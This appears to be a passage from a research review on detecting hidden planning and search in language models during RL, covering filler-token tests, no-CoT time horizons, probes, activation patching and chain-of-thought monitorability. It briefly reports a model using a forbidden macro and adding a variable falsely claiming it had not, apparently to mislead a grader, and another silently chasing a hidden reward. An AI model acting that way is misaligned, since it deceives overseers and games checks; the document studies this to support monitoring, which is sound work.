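| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
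| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points from repeats and lost 21 from filler, so a lab that tested only filler would have missed the model's large gain from extra computation. Repeats slightly hurt GPT-5.1 but clearly helped GPT-5.2, which is similar to the change a monitor would look for between checkpoints. But these are separate releases that may differ in many ways, and baseline accuracy also rose considerably.

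The effect of filler can depend heavily on its type. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks. Every type of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with arithmetic, where accuracy stayed near zero. On multiplication, the model scored 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy to almost zero. Such a drop is weak evidence about the model's capacity for internal computation, so a lab should test several types of filler on the pre-RL checkpoint and discard those that disrupt it.

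The gain also depends on the task. DeepSeek V3 showed no reliable gain on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, but when it had to recall two facts and add the numbers in *Reading Between the Dots*, fifty dots raised its accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%. On the same task, fifty counting tokens raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%.

Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability. Above that threshold, repeats let them solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long, and this benefit stays roughly constant as models improve. The benefit from filler grows more smoothly and levels off at about the same point.

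A frontier model has probably passed the threshold before its RL run begins, so *G* may barely change even if RL teaches the model to search. This is a serious difficulty for the monitoring proposal. Labs would do better to look for tasks on which the pre-RL checkpoint gains nothing from extra computation, since a new gain would stand out there.

### The no-CoT time horizon

The plain condition is useful in itself, because it shows how much a model can do without writing anything down. Researchers summarise this as a no-CoT time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can do half the time when it must answer immediately. They fit a curve such as

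$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 h)}}$$

where *h* is the human solving time and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the model's results. The chance of success is 50% when $h = 2^{a/b}$, which is the horizon.

Greenblatt introduced the measure for mathematics in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. In the filler experiments, which used the same kind of estimate, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes when the prompt included each problem five times. One problem in that range is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs.

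*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a summary by Ward, Gould and Woodruff of their paper with 18 co-authors, reports the broadest measurement. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and software tool use. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The researchers cite a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning.

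Human solving times are a weak point because the researchers had measurements for only some of the benchmarks and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for many others. They added a second scale, the smallest number of reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each problem. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days (interval 341 to 571). The two scales broadly agree, and the trend also held when the researchers kept only questions with measured human times.

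If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plotting. They call their figures a lower bound, partly because answering without thinking first may be unusual for reasoning models.

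A more recent estimate is far ahead of this trend. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover puts an internal OpenAI model at 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. Ward and colleagues expected that level in 2030. Even at the fastest doubling time in their confidence interval, going from 3 minutes to 15 would take almost 13 months, and GPT-5.5 only came out in 2026. draganover also found that models built on base models with lower perplexity have greater no-CoT ability, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports the same relationship.

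The estimate probably rests on the relationship with perplexity rather than a direct test of the model, so it is much less certain than the figure for GPT-5.5. But if it is even roughly right, forecasts based on past releases are a poor guide to what a lab will find in its next run. OpenAI could check the estimate by testing the model, but outsiders have no access to it. Even with public models, outsiders can't always switch reasoning off through the public interface. Barlark notes that the analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of its answers.

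For monitoring, the horizon complements the gain because it can keep rising after the benefit of filler has levelled off, and a lab can calculate it from answers it has already collected. But it measures everything a model can do without writing, including recall. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks contain some factual questions, so memorised knowledge contributes to the result.

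### Why a gain does not prove search

A model can use extra computation in many ways that involve no comparison of plans:

- **Recall.** Filler may give the model more chances to retrieve a fact, or to retrieve two facts and combine them. Two of the tasks in *Reading Between the Dots* work like this. In one, the model has to identify something such as a city or a chemical element and then pick out a letter of its name.
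- **Parallel arithmetic.** In an expression like (37 × 12) + (58 × 9), a model can work out the two products side by side. Greenblatt found gains on word problems too, but says that his results are entirely consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic.
- **A longer fixed procedure.** Extra loops might let a network carry out eight steps of a calculation where it previously managed five. If each step follows from the last, the network has no alternatives to choose between.

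Some gains may not come from working on the problem. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added tokens to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, and accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points. Smaller models benefited most, and almost any token helped them. The extra tokens probably helped these models retrieve the answer or cope with the format, since the weakest models are unlikely to be doing the most internal search.

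RL could itself create a false signal. It trains a model to write at length before each answer, so answering immediately becomes less familiar as the run goes on. Filler might restore some of the usual distance between question and answer. Accuracy without filler would then fall during the run while accuracy with filler held steady, and *G* would rise even though the model had learned nothing new about planning. A lab should therefore check which accuracy changed, because a rise in accuracy with filler is much more interesting than a fall in accuracy without it.

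The test can also miss search, because a transformer might search within a single pass and gain nothing from filler. Similarly, some of the Sokoban agents planned but gained almost nothing from waiting.

### Puzzles that separate search from its imitations

A lab can narrow down the explanation by varying how much search a puzzle requires while keeping everything else the same. One suitable puzzle uses a map of one-way toll roads between places with invented names. The roads branch out from a starting point and never rejoin, and the model must name the end point with the lowest total toll. The prompt lists every toll, so outside knowledge doesn't help.

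Two maps can have the same number of possible routes but different depths. A map with two roads at each junction and four steps to the end has 2⁴ = 16 routes, and so does a map with four roads at each junction and two steps (4² = 16). A model that guesses an end point has a one in sixteen chance on either map. The deeper map has 30 roads and the wider one has 20, so the lab would add ten irrelevant roads to the wider map to make the prompts equally long. It would also discard any map that a model could solve without looking ahead, by always taking the cheapest next road.

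Each map needs two companion questions. One names a single end point and asks what it costs to get there, which involves following a route but not choosing one. The other removes the map and lists sixteen sums, one for each route, and asks which is smallest. This involves the same arithmetic and comparison, but no routes. The possible explanations then predict different changes in *G* over the run:

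| What RL improved | Cheapest end point | Cost of one named end point | Smallest of sixteen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the map | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Arithmetic | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Following long chains | Rises, mainly on deep maps | Rises, mainly on deep maps | Little change |
| Searching among routes | Rises | Little change | Little change |

Comparing the effects of filler and extra loops provides another check. Filler should help most on the wide map if the model evaluates many routes side by side, while extra loops should help most on the deep map if the model has too few sequential steps.

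Existing puzzles don't necessarily allow these distinctions. In the branching maps that Xu and colleagues used, a model can avoid comparing routes by working backward from the given end point, because it won't meet a junction until it reaches the centre. Those maps are still good for measuring how many steps a model can follow internally. The results also help with setting the difficulty, since every checkpoint would probably fail on a map much deeper than the seven steps their best model managed, and the test would then show no difference between checkpoints.

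The companion questions need adjusting too, because following one route is much easier than comparing sixteen. A model that already answers nearly all of them correctly has little room to improve. Longer tolls would make the sums harder and lower accuracy enough to make gains visible. The lab would have to make these adjustments using the pre-RL checkpoint and then keep the puzzles unchanged.

A rise confined to the cheapest-route question would be much better evidence of search than a general gain from filler. It could still come from a shortcut that the puzzle's designers overlooked, and researchers would have to look inside the model to rule that out. A model that compares routes should represent the costs of end points it later rejects, and changing one of those costs in its activations should change its answer.

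## Finding plans in a language model's activations

A language model's plan could be about almost anything, so most studies use tasks where researchers know in advance what kind of plan to look for. Many use rhyming couplets, because choosing the second line's last word early makes it easier to write a line that rhymes.

### Reading future words with probes

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a typical probing experiment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and asked other models to complete them. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, a model might write a line that ends in "night". The researchers saved the activations *h* at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A linear probe then converted them into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

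$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training adjusts the numbers in *W* and *b* until the probe gives a high probability to the rhyming word that the model went on to write. A probe can memorise its training examples, so the researchers trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on the other 200.

The probe's accuracy means little without baselines, and at least three are useful:

- **Word frequency.** A probe can score points by guessing common words. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes could predict the token eight places ahead no better than a model that knew only how often each token occurs. The rhyming word was also about eight tokens ahead on average, but there the probes did far better.
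- **Other positions.** If the model settles on a rhyme at the line break, a probe should do better there than on the first word of the second line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, this gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 points at 27 billion. The small Qwen3 and Llama-3 models had no clear gap, but the largest ones did.
- **Simple properties of the prompt.** A probe may pick up something about the question that happens to predict the output.

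In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an example of the third problem. They probed models at the start of their written reasoning to see whether the activations revealed how long the reasoning would be. The probes did well on Parity, a task in which the model works through a list of digits and says whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times. But longer lists take longer to work through, so the probe only needed to detect the length of the prompt. Predictions were much worse on a task about whether two points on a map are connected, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between them.

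The same researchers tested how early a probe could read the final answer. They covered twelve tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight model they had trained with RL to reason about these tasks. On Parity, the probe for the RL-trained model was 51% accurate, which is chance, when the model had one digit left to count, and 97% accurate once the model had counted it. On general knowledge questions, the probe could often read an answer near the start, but this answer was less accurate than the one the model gave when it had to answer immediately. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that models mostly work a step or two ahead and sometimes have a rough early impression of the answer.

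This is evidence against long-range planning during written reasoning, at least in these two models. It is weaker evidence about what a model can do when it can't write out its reasoning, since a model that can write out each step gains little from working out the ending first.

### Why a readable future is not a plan

Hanna and Ameisen object to probes because a model's future tokens can be predicted from its activations even when it is just printing 0, 2, 4, 6. This objection is particularly serious for RL runs, because RL can make a model's outputs more regular. In the study by Xu, Yu and colleagues, the RL-trained model wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning per problem, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. Its next few tokens were also much easier to predict from its activations, especially on tasks where its reasoning followed a pattern. The two models differ in other ways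 too, but probe accuracy could easily rise during a run just because the model's outputs had become more regular.

A second difficulty is that activations contain information the model never uses. At the line break, a transformer can copy the sound of the earlier word "fright" into the current activations. The probe will detect the rhyme even if no later computation uses it.

Ma and Rui checked for this with activation patching. They ran a model on a first line with a different rhyme, saved its activations at the line break, and inserted them into the original run. If the model uses what is stored there, its second line should end in the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 63% of attempts at the best layer, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78% across five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never happened, even though the probes had worked well on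 both. These models still got the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A monitor that relied on probes would have flagged all three models, although only one was using the information at the line break.

The researchers also found that, in Gemma, a few attention heads around layer 30 copy the rhyme from the rhyming word to the line break. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching five together, in a more precise version of the test, changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts. A lab that edited components one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a plan has no influence.

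### Evidence that a planned word shapes the text before it

Even a successful patch may show only that the model has stored which sound to use. Planning should also affect the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning with two conditions, forward planning for the effect on the later word and backward planning for the effect on the text before it.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent *Austin* as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from saying "Austin", which meets the first condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of *Austin* probably doesn't shape the context. Ma and Rui's patching experiment tests only the first condition, because it counts changed rhymes but doesn't measure changes to the rest of the line.

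The first causal evidence for both came from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found representations of possible rhymes, including *rabbit*, at the end of the first line. Editing these representations changed the final word and the words leading up to it. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because the model's weights are not public.

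Hanna and Ameisen used similar methods on open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. An individual activation in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they relied on transcoders. A transcoder replaces one block of a layer. It learns to reproduce the block's outputs from the same inputs, using a very large set of units, nearly all of which are zero on any given input. Each unit, or feature, tends to respond to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then calculate how much each feature directly increases the others and the output, and draw the result as a diagram called a feature circuit.

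The main task was choosing between "a" and "an" before a planned word such as "accountant". All the models usually got "a" right. The two smallest models never wrote "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In its circuits, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an", which made "an" more likely.

To test these circuits, the researchers wrote rules for picking out the features related to the planned word. They then changed those features in two ways:

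- **Ablation.** In examples that a model had got right, they set its planning features to zero. Its performance fell on the "an" cases.
- **Boosting.** In examples that a model had got wrong, they multiplied its planning features by five. Its performance on the "an" cases improved drastically.

Neither change had much effect on the "a" cases, probably because the model writes "a" by default. As a control, the researchers made the same changes to random features. Setting those to zero occasionally did harm, but boosting them never helped.

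When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features such as those for saying "an". This counts against the simpler explanation that the *accountant* feature pushes directly towards "an", with no planning in between. They also doubt that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, because they found the same kind of planning in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is unlikely to be a single word.

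The models with 4 and 8 billion weights are the most interesting for a monitor. They often failed the task, yet boosting their planning features led them to write "an". When they failed, far fewer of these features were active than when they succeeded. The smallest models rarely had any active, while the largest had many whether they succeeded or failed. Some of the mechanism therefore appeared at smaller sizes than reliable behaviour did. If training follows the same order, editing activations could reveal planning earlier than the model's answers do. However, this evidence comes from finished models of different sizes, and nobody has shown that checkpoints of a single model go through the same stages.

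The models were much weaker at planning further ahead. The researchers collected the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics and had each model write the second. The 14-billion-weight model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. The largest models showed forward planning in up to about 40% of cases, switching to a new rhyme when the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another.

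To test for backward planning, they took the second lines that the models had written under this steering and removed the last word. If the models had written these lines to lead up to the new rhyme, the lines should have made that rhyme easier to produce than the original lines did, but they made no difference. The circuits suggest that the model writes most of the line with little influence from the rhyme, detects that the line is about to end, and only then retrieves the rhyme sound from the earlier text. In a minority of couplets, the largest model did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

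The mechanisms for planning "a" or "an" also differed from those for planning a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, so a monitor would have to cover many tasks.

They also suggest why RL might change this. In pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for "an" loses little, because the training text supplies the correct next word. In RL, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments did not compare models before and after RL.

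### Tools that need no list of concepts

All of these experiments require researchers to know what to look for. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words from activations without a predefined list of concepts, so they might reveal plans that nobody thought to test for.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first receives a set of activations and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. RL rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close, so it learns to include the information the second copy needs. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

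Nothing in this training requires the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked them in several ways:

- **Known information.** They tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations ought to encode, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved over training, though sometimes only slightly.
- **Hidden codes.** The two copies might have developed a private code that looks like English. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information.
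- **Edits.** On the carrot couplet, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote them to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. They may name the wrong king from the right dynasty, or quote sentences that do not exist. The rate of false statements did not fall with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A lab should therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by other means.

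During RL training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had used none. According to the method's descriptions, the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although its written output contained none of this reasoning.

The second method, the Jacobian lens, finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

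$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying new activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context.

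In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The soldier marched into the night" and the lens showed *fight* at the start of the next line. The model then wrote a line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for *fight* with the one for *light*, the line ended in "morning light". The earlier word "coming" had also changed to suit the new rhyme, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

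Gurnee and colleagues tested the method more systematically on questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping *spider* for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for *spider* might have contained some of the pattern for 8, so the researchers also swapped the patterns for the answers directly. Those swaps took effect at later layers, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

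The lens is limited as a search monitor because it can only show concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it misses computation that the model does automatically. For example, Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break the lines at the right width, which requires counting characters. No count appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping one count for another did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the count appeared and swapping it changed the answer. An RL run gives a model a lot of practice, so a search routine might become automatic in the same way and never show up in the lens.

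### From a planned word to a comparison of plans

Most of this research shows that a model can hold one planned word in its activations and write towards it, but not that the model compares alternatives, as internal search requires. Lindsey and colleagues did find several possible rhymes, but the model could have recalled words that rhyme with "grab it" from memory and chosen one without predicting how the line would turn out.

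A toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes somewhat closer to showing evaluation. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In the descriptions of its activations, it was weighing odd against even. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit affected the model's choice even though it changed only the consequence of that choice. But the task had only two options and one step, the prompt stated the reward, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

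The most direct evidence comes from a different kind of model, a latent reasoning transformer, which reasons in its activations over many steps instead of writing its reasoning down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) decoded such a model's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions at every step. The model first spread its probability over several answers, then settled on a favourite. In 32% of cases it later abandoned this favourite for another answer, usually leaving a tempting wrong answer for the correct one. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. Replacing the wrong answers with implausible ones shortened the initial exploratory phase by 54%.

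This looks much more like search than a planned rhyme does, and it occurs in the kind of design where the theoretical case is strongest. But the question supplies the candidate answers, so the model does not have to construct any plans. The leading answer could also change because evidence for one candidate slowly builds up, which might happen in a model that never compares consequences.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compress the activations of ordinary language models into short codes and measure how much information the codes carry about other valid continuations, including on path-finding tasks. Like a probe, this method can show that information about alternatives is present, but only an intervention could show that the model uses it to choose.

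The toll-road puzzle would allow a more decisive test. The lab would train a probe to read the cost of a route that the model goes on to reject. But adding tolls is linear, so if the activations held only the separate tolls, a linear probe could add them itself and appear to find a total the model never calculated. The lab could avoid this by changing the rules so that travellers pay only the highest toll on their route, which a linear probe can't work out exactly from the separate tolls. It would also need a baseline probe that receives the tolls directly, to show how closely a linear probe can estimate the highest toll from the tolls alone.

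The lab would then edit the model's representation of a route's cost. Suppose the model chooses a route that costs 14 over one that costs 17. Lowering the represented cost of the rejected route to 15 should not change the answer, but lowering it to 13 should make the model choose that route. If the answer switched at about the point where the two costs are equal on many maps, a rule of thumb or a remembered answer would explain the result poorly. None of the language-model studies above includes a test of this kind.

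### A procedure for checkpoints

None of these studies followed a language model through an RL run, so a lab would have to adapt their methods. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Fix the prompts.** The lab chooses a set that covers several kinds of planning, such as grammatical agreement, couplets and route puzzles, along with ordinary text as a control. It keeps them out of training.
2. **Train the first probe.** The lab trains a probe on the checkpoint from just before RL and freezes it, which means that it never changes the probe again.
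3. **Test each checkpoint with two probes.** One is the frozen probe. The other is a new probe of the same size, which the lab trains on the current checkpoint with the same number of examples.
4. **Intervene if either score rises.** The lab patches or edits the activations that the probe reads and checks whether both the planned output and the text before it change. It repeats the edit on the pre-RL checkpoint and with random changes of the same size.

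The lab needs two probes because RL changes the weights, so the same information may end up in a different pattern of activations. A frozen probe can lose track of a plan that is still there. A retrained probe will find it again, but can't show whether the pattern is old or new. In the following illustration, both probes scored 40% before the run:

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
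|---|---|---|
| 24% | 41% | The representation has moved, but is no easier to read |
| 41% | 58% | The model represents something new, or in a new form |
| 57% | 59% | A representation that existed before RL has become stronger or more common |
| 41% | 42% | Nothing readable has changed, or the probe is looking for the wrong concept |

The second row is the best candidate for a new ability, but the third is also worth testing with an intervention, since RL might teach a model to act on information it already represented. A model could also start using an old representation without changing either score, so the lab should run the intervention at a few scheduled checkpoints even if the scores haven't changed.

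Both scores could also rise because the model's outputs have become more regular. To control for this, the lab can compare checkpoints only on prompts where they produce the same planned word. It can also train a separate small model to predict that word from the prompt alone. If the prompt now predicts the word as well as the activations do, the higher scores are not evidence of planning.

The cost varies a great deal between methods:

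| Method | Preparation | Work at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | About 1,200 prompts, if the lab follows Ma and Rui | One short answer per prompt and a small classifier for each layer |
| Activation patching | A few pairs of prompts | About 12,000 short answers to test two positions in a 60-layer model |
| Feature circuits | Transcoders for every layer, which Ma and Rui compare to a second training run | About one GPU-day for experiments like Hanna and Ameisen's |
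| Jacobian lens | Calculating the average effects over 1,000 prompts | A matrix multiplication per reading, plus recalculation if the weights have changed much |
| Natural language autoencoder | 24 GPU-days for the RL stage on a 27-billion-weight model | About 500 tokens of text for each set of activations |

The patching figure is based on Ma and Rui's design of five prompt pairs with twenty samples each. Probes and patching take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method takes too much compute to apply to every token of a production RL run, so a lab would probably use it only on transcripts that probes or patching had flagged.

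A lab could reuse one autoencoder throughout the run. The researchers found that theirs transferred well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. The autoencoder would face the same problem as a frozen probe, so the lab should measure its reconstruction error at each checkpoint and distrust the descriptions if the error grows. The lab should take the same precaution with transcoders.

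### Whether AI agents can do the analysis

Researchers' time may be a bigger constraint than computing power, since someone has to choose the concepts, design the edits and interpret the results. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how much of this work AI agents could do. They gave six agents the trained Sokoban network and asked them, as a team, whether it forms plans and how the plans guide its behaviour. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, inside a simulated research community called Station. They had no internet access or human help during the runs.

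Before the experiment, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into eleven parts. The agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 parts (75.8%) over three runs. They were better at finding concepts to probe than at changing the network's behaviour through those concepts, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. Other agent systems rediscovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, largely because they chose unsuitable concepts early on and did not correct this later.

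The models might have read the original paper in training, since it came out in 2025. But the weaker systems used the same models or close relatives, so memory alone can't explain Station's score. The team's organisation mattered more. Station had a supervisor that discouraged agents from abandoning a line of research, and it regularly made them reconsider whether their work was worthwhile. Without these two features the score fell to 57.9%, with the largest drop on the findings about interventions.

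The agents' judgement was poor in other respects. One of the original Sokoban paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Most were about minor details.

A lab could therefore have human researchers choose the concepts and design the interventions on the pre-RL checkpoint, with agents suggesting further concepts to probe. Agents would then retrain the probes and repeat the edits at later checkpoints, which is a much better-defined job than the one Du and Chung gave agents. People would still need to examine any intervention that appeared to work, and some that appeared to fail, because the agents were weakest at interventions.

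## Separating what reinforcement learning adds from what the model already had

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, and often from supervised training, when RL begins. If a late checkpoint solves more route puzzles than an early one, RL may have taught the model to search, or it may have brought out an ability the model already had. The lab needs to know which, because returning to an earlier RL checkpoint won't remove an ability the model had before RL.

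### What pretraining contributes

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated training data affect a model. It used two proxies for how well a person or program can monitor a model through its chain of thought (CoT). These were no-CoT ability and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can deliberately reshape or obscure its written reasoning. The study did not measure internal search.

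Lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes raised models' ability to perform tasks without a chain of thought, while RL and model-generated data could raise controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

No-CoT ability matters more for a search monitor, because a model that can't reason without writing can't plan without writing. On this evidence, a lab that tests its model only during RL could miss much of the growth in that ability. But OpenAI's finding doesn't show that RL leaves no-CoT ability unchanged. A model's score could also stay flat while its method changed from recall to search.

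Pretraining loss is the average surprise of a base model (a model that has had only pretraining) at each token of unseen text. If the model gives the correct token $x_i$ a probability $p(x_i)$, then over $n$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity plausibly brings better unwritten reasoning, because books and web pages often give a result without the steps that led to it, and the model has to predict that result without writing the steps down. Pretraining therefore rewards unwritten reasoning directly, whereas most RL lets the model write out its steps before answering.

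In December 2026, draganover reported a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT ability. That fits this explanation, but a correlation across finished models can't establish the cause alone, because developers with better base models may also do more RL. The analysis also excluded the Claude models that often kept reasoning. Post-training may well cause that behavior, so the exclusion could have removed some of the models that RL had changed most.

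In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov analyzed 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The logarithm of the base model's perplexity and the release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. The data excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine.

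About half of that progress therefore came from something other than lower perplexity, such as better RL or longer reasoning. Reasoning models' scores on the index benefit from their written reasoning, so the same split may not hold for no-CoT ability. A developer could check this by repeating the calculation with the no-CoT time horizon as the outcome and the amount of RL as an additional predictor.

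OpenAI's findings about RL also vary between studies. Its December 2025 paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, found no meaningful loss of monitorability from RL. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose with model size but fell with more post-training, whereas the November study found that RL can raise controllability. The effect probably depends on the model and the training recipe, so a lab can't rely on published results to predict the effect in its own run.

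Outside tests can detect an overall trend in monitorability but not its source. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. To find out which stage of training was responsible, they would need models from before and after each stage.

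### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Architecture is the other influence on no-CoT ability in OpenAI's study. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its activations through some of its layers several times before producing a token. The Sokoban network, with its repeated ticks, is a small example of recurrent depth.

More loops let a model complete a longer chain of dependent steps without writing anything down, which makes more search possible. For example, a model can follow two routes in parallel, but it can't compare where they end until it has finished both. The model may still use the extra loops for something other than search.

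Redwood Research gives a rough formula for the longest chain of unreadable operations in a standard transformer:

$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations per token at each layer, $n$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, $d = 8{,}192$ and $n = 131{,}072$, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations, for a total of 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 operations. If the model runs 40 of its layers three times each on the original text, its activations pass through 140 layers and the total rises to 12,040.

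Redwood Research says that no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 on this measure. It estimates that even doubling the depth through looping would equal years of ordinary scaling.

Most of what the public knows about recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra comes from the press. *The Information* reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra uses the technique, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI used it for only part of the architecture.

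In a narrower public reply, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But a factor of two could matter for search, because it might let a model follow a chain about twice as long.

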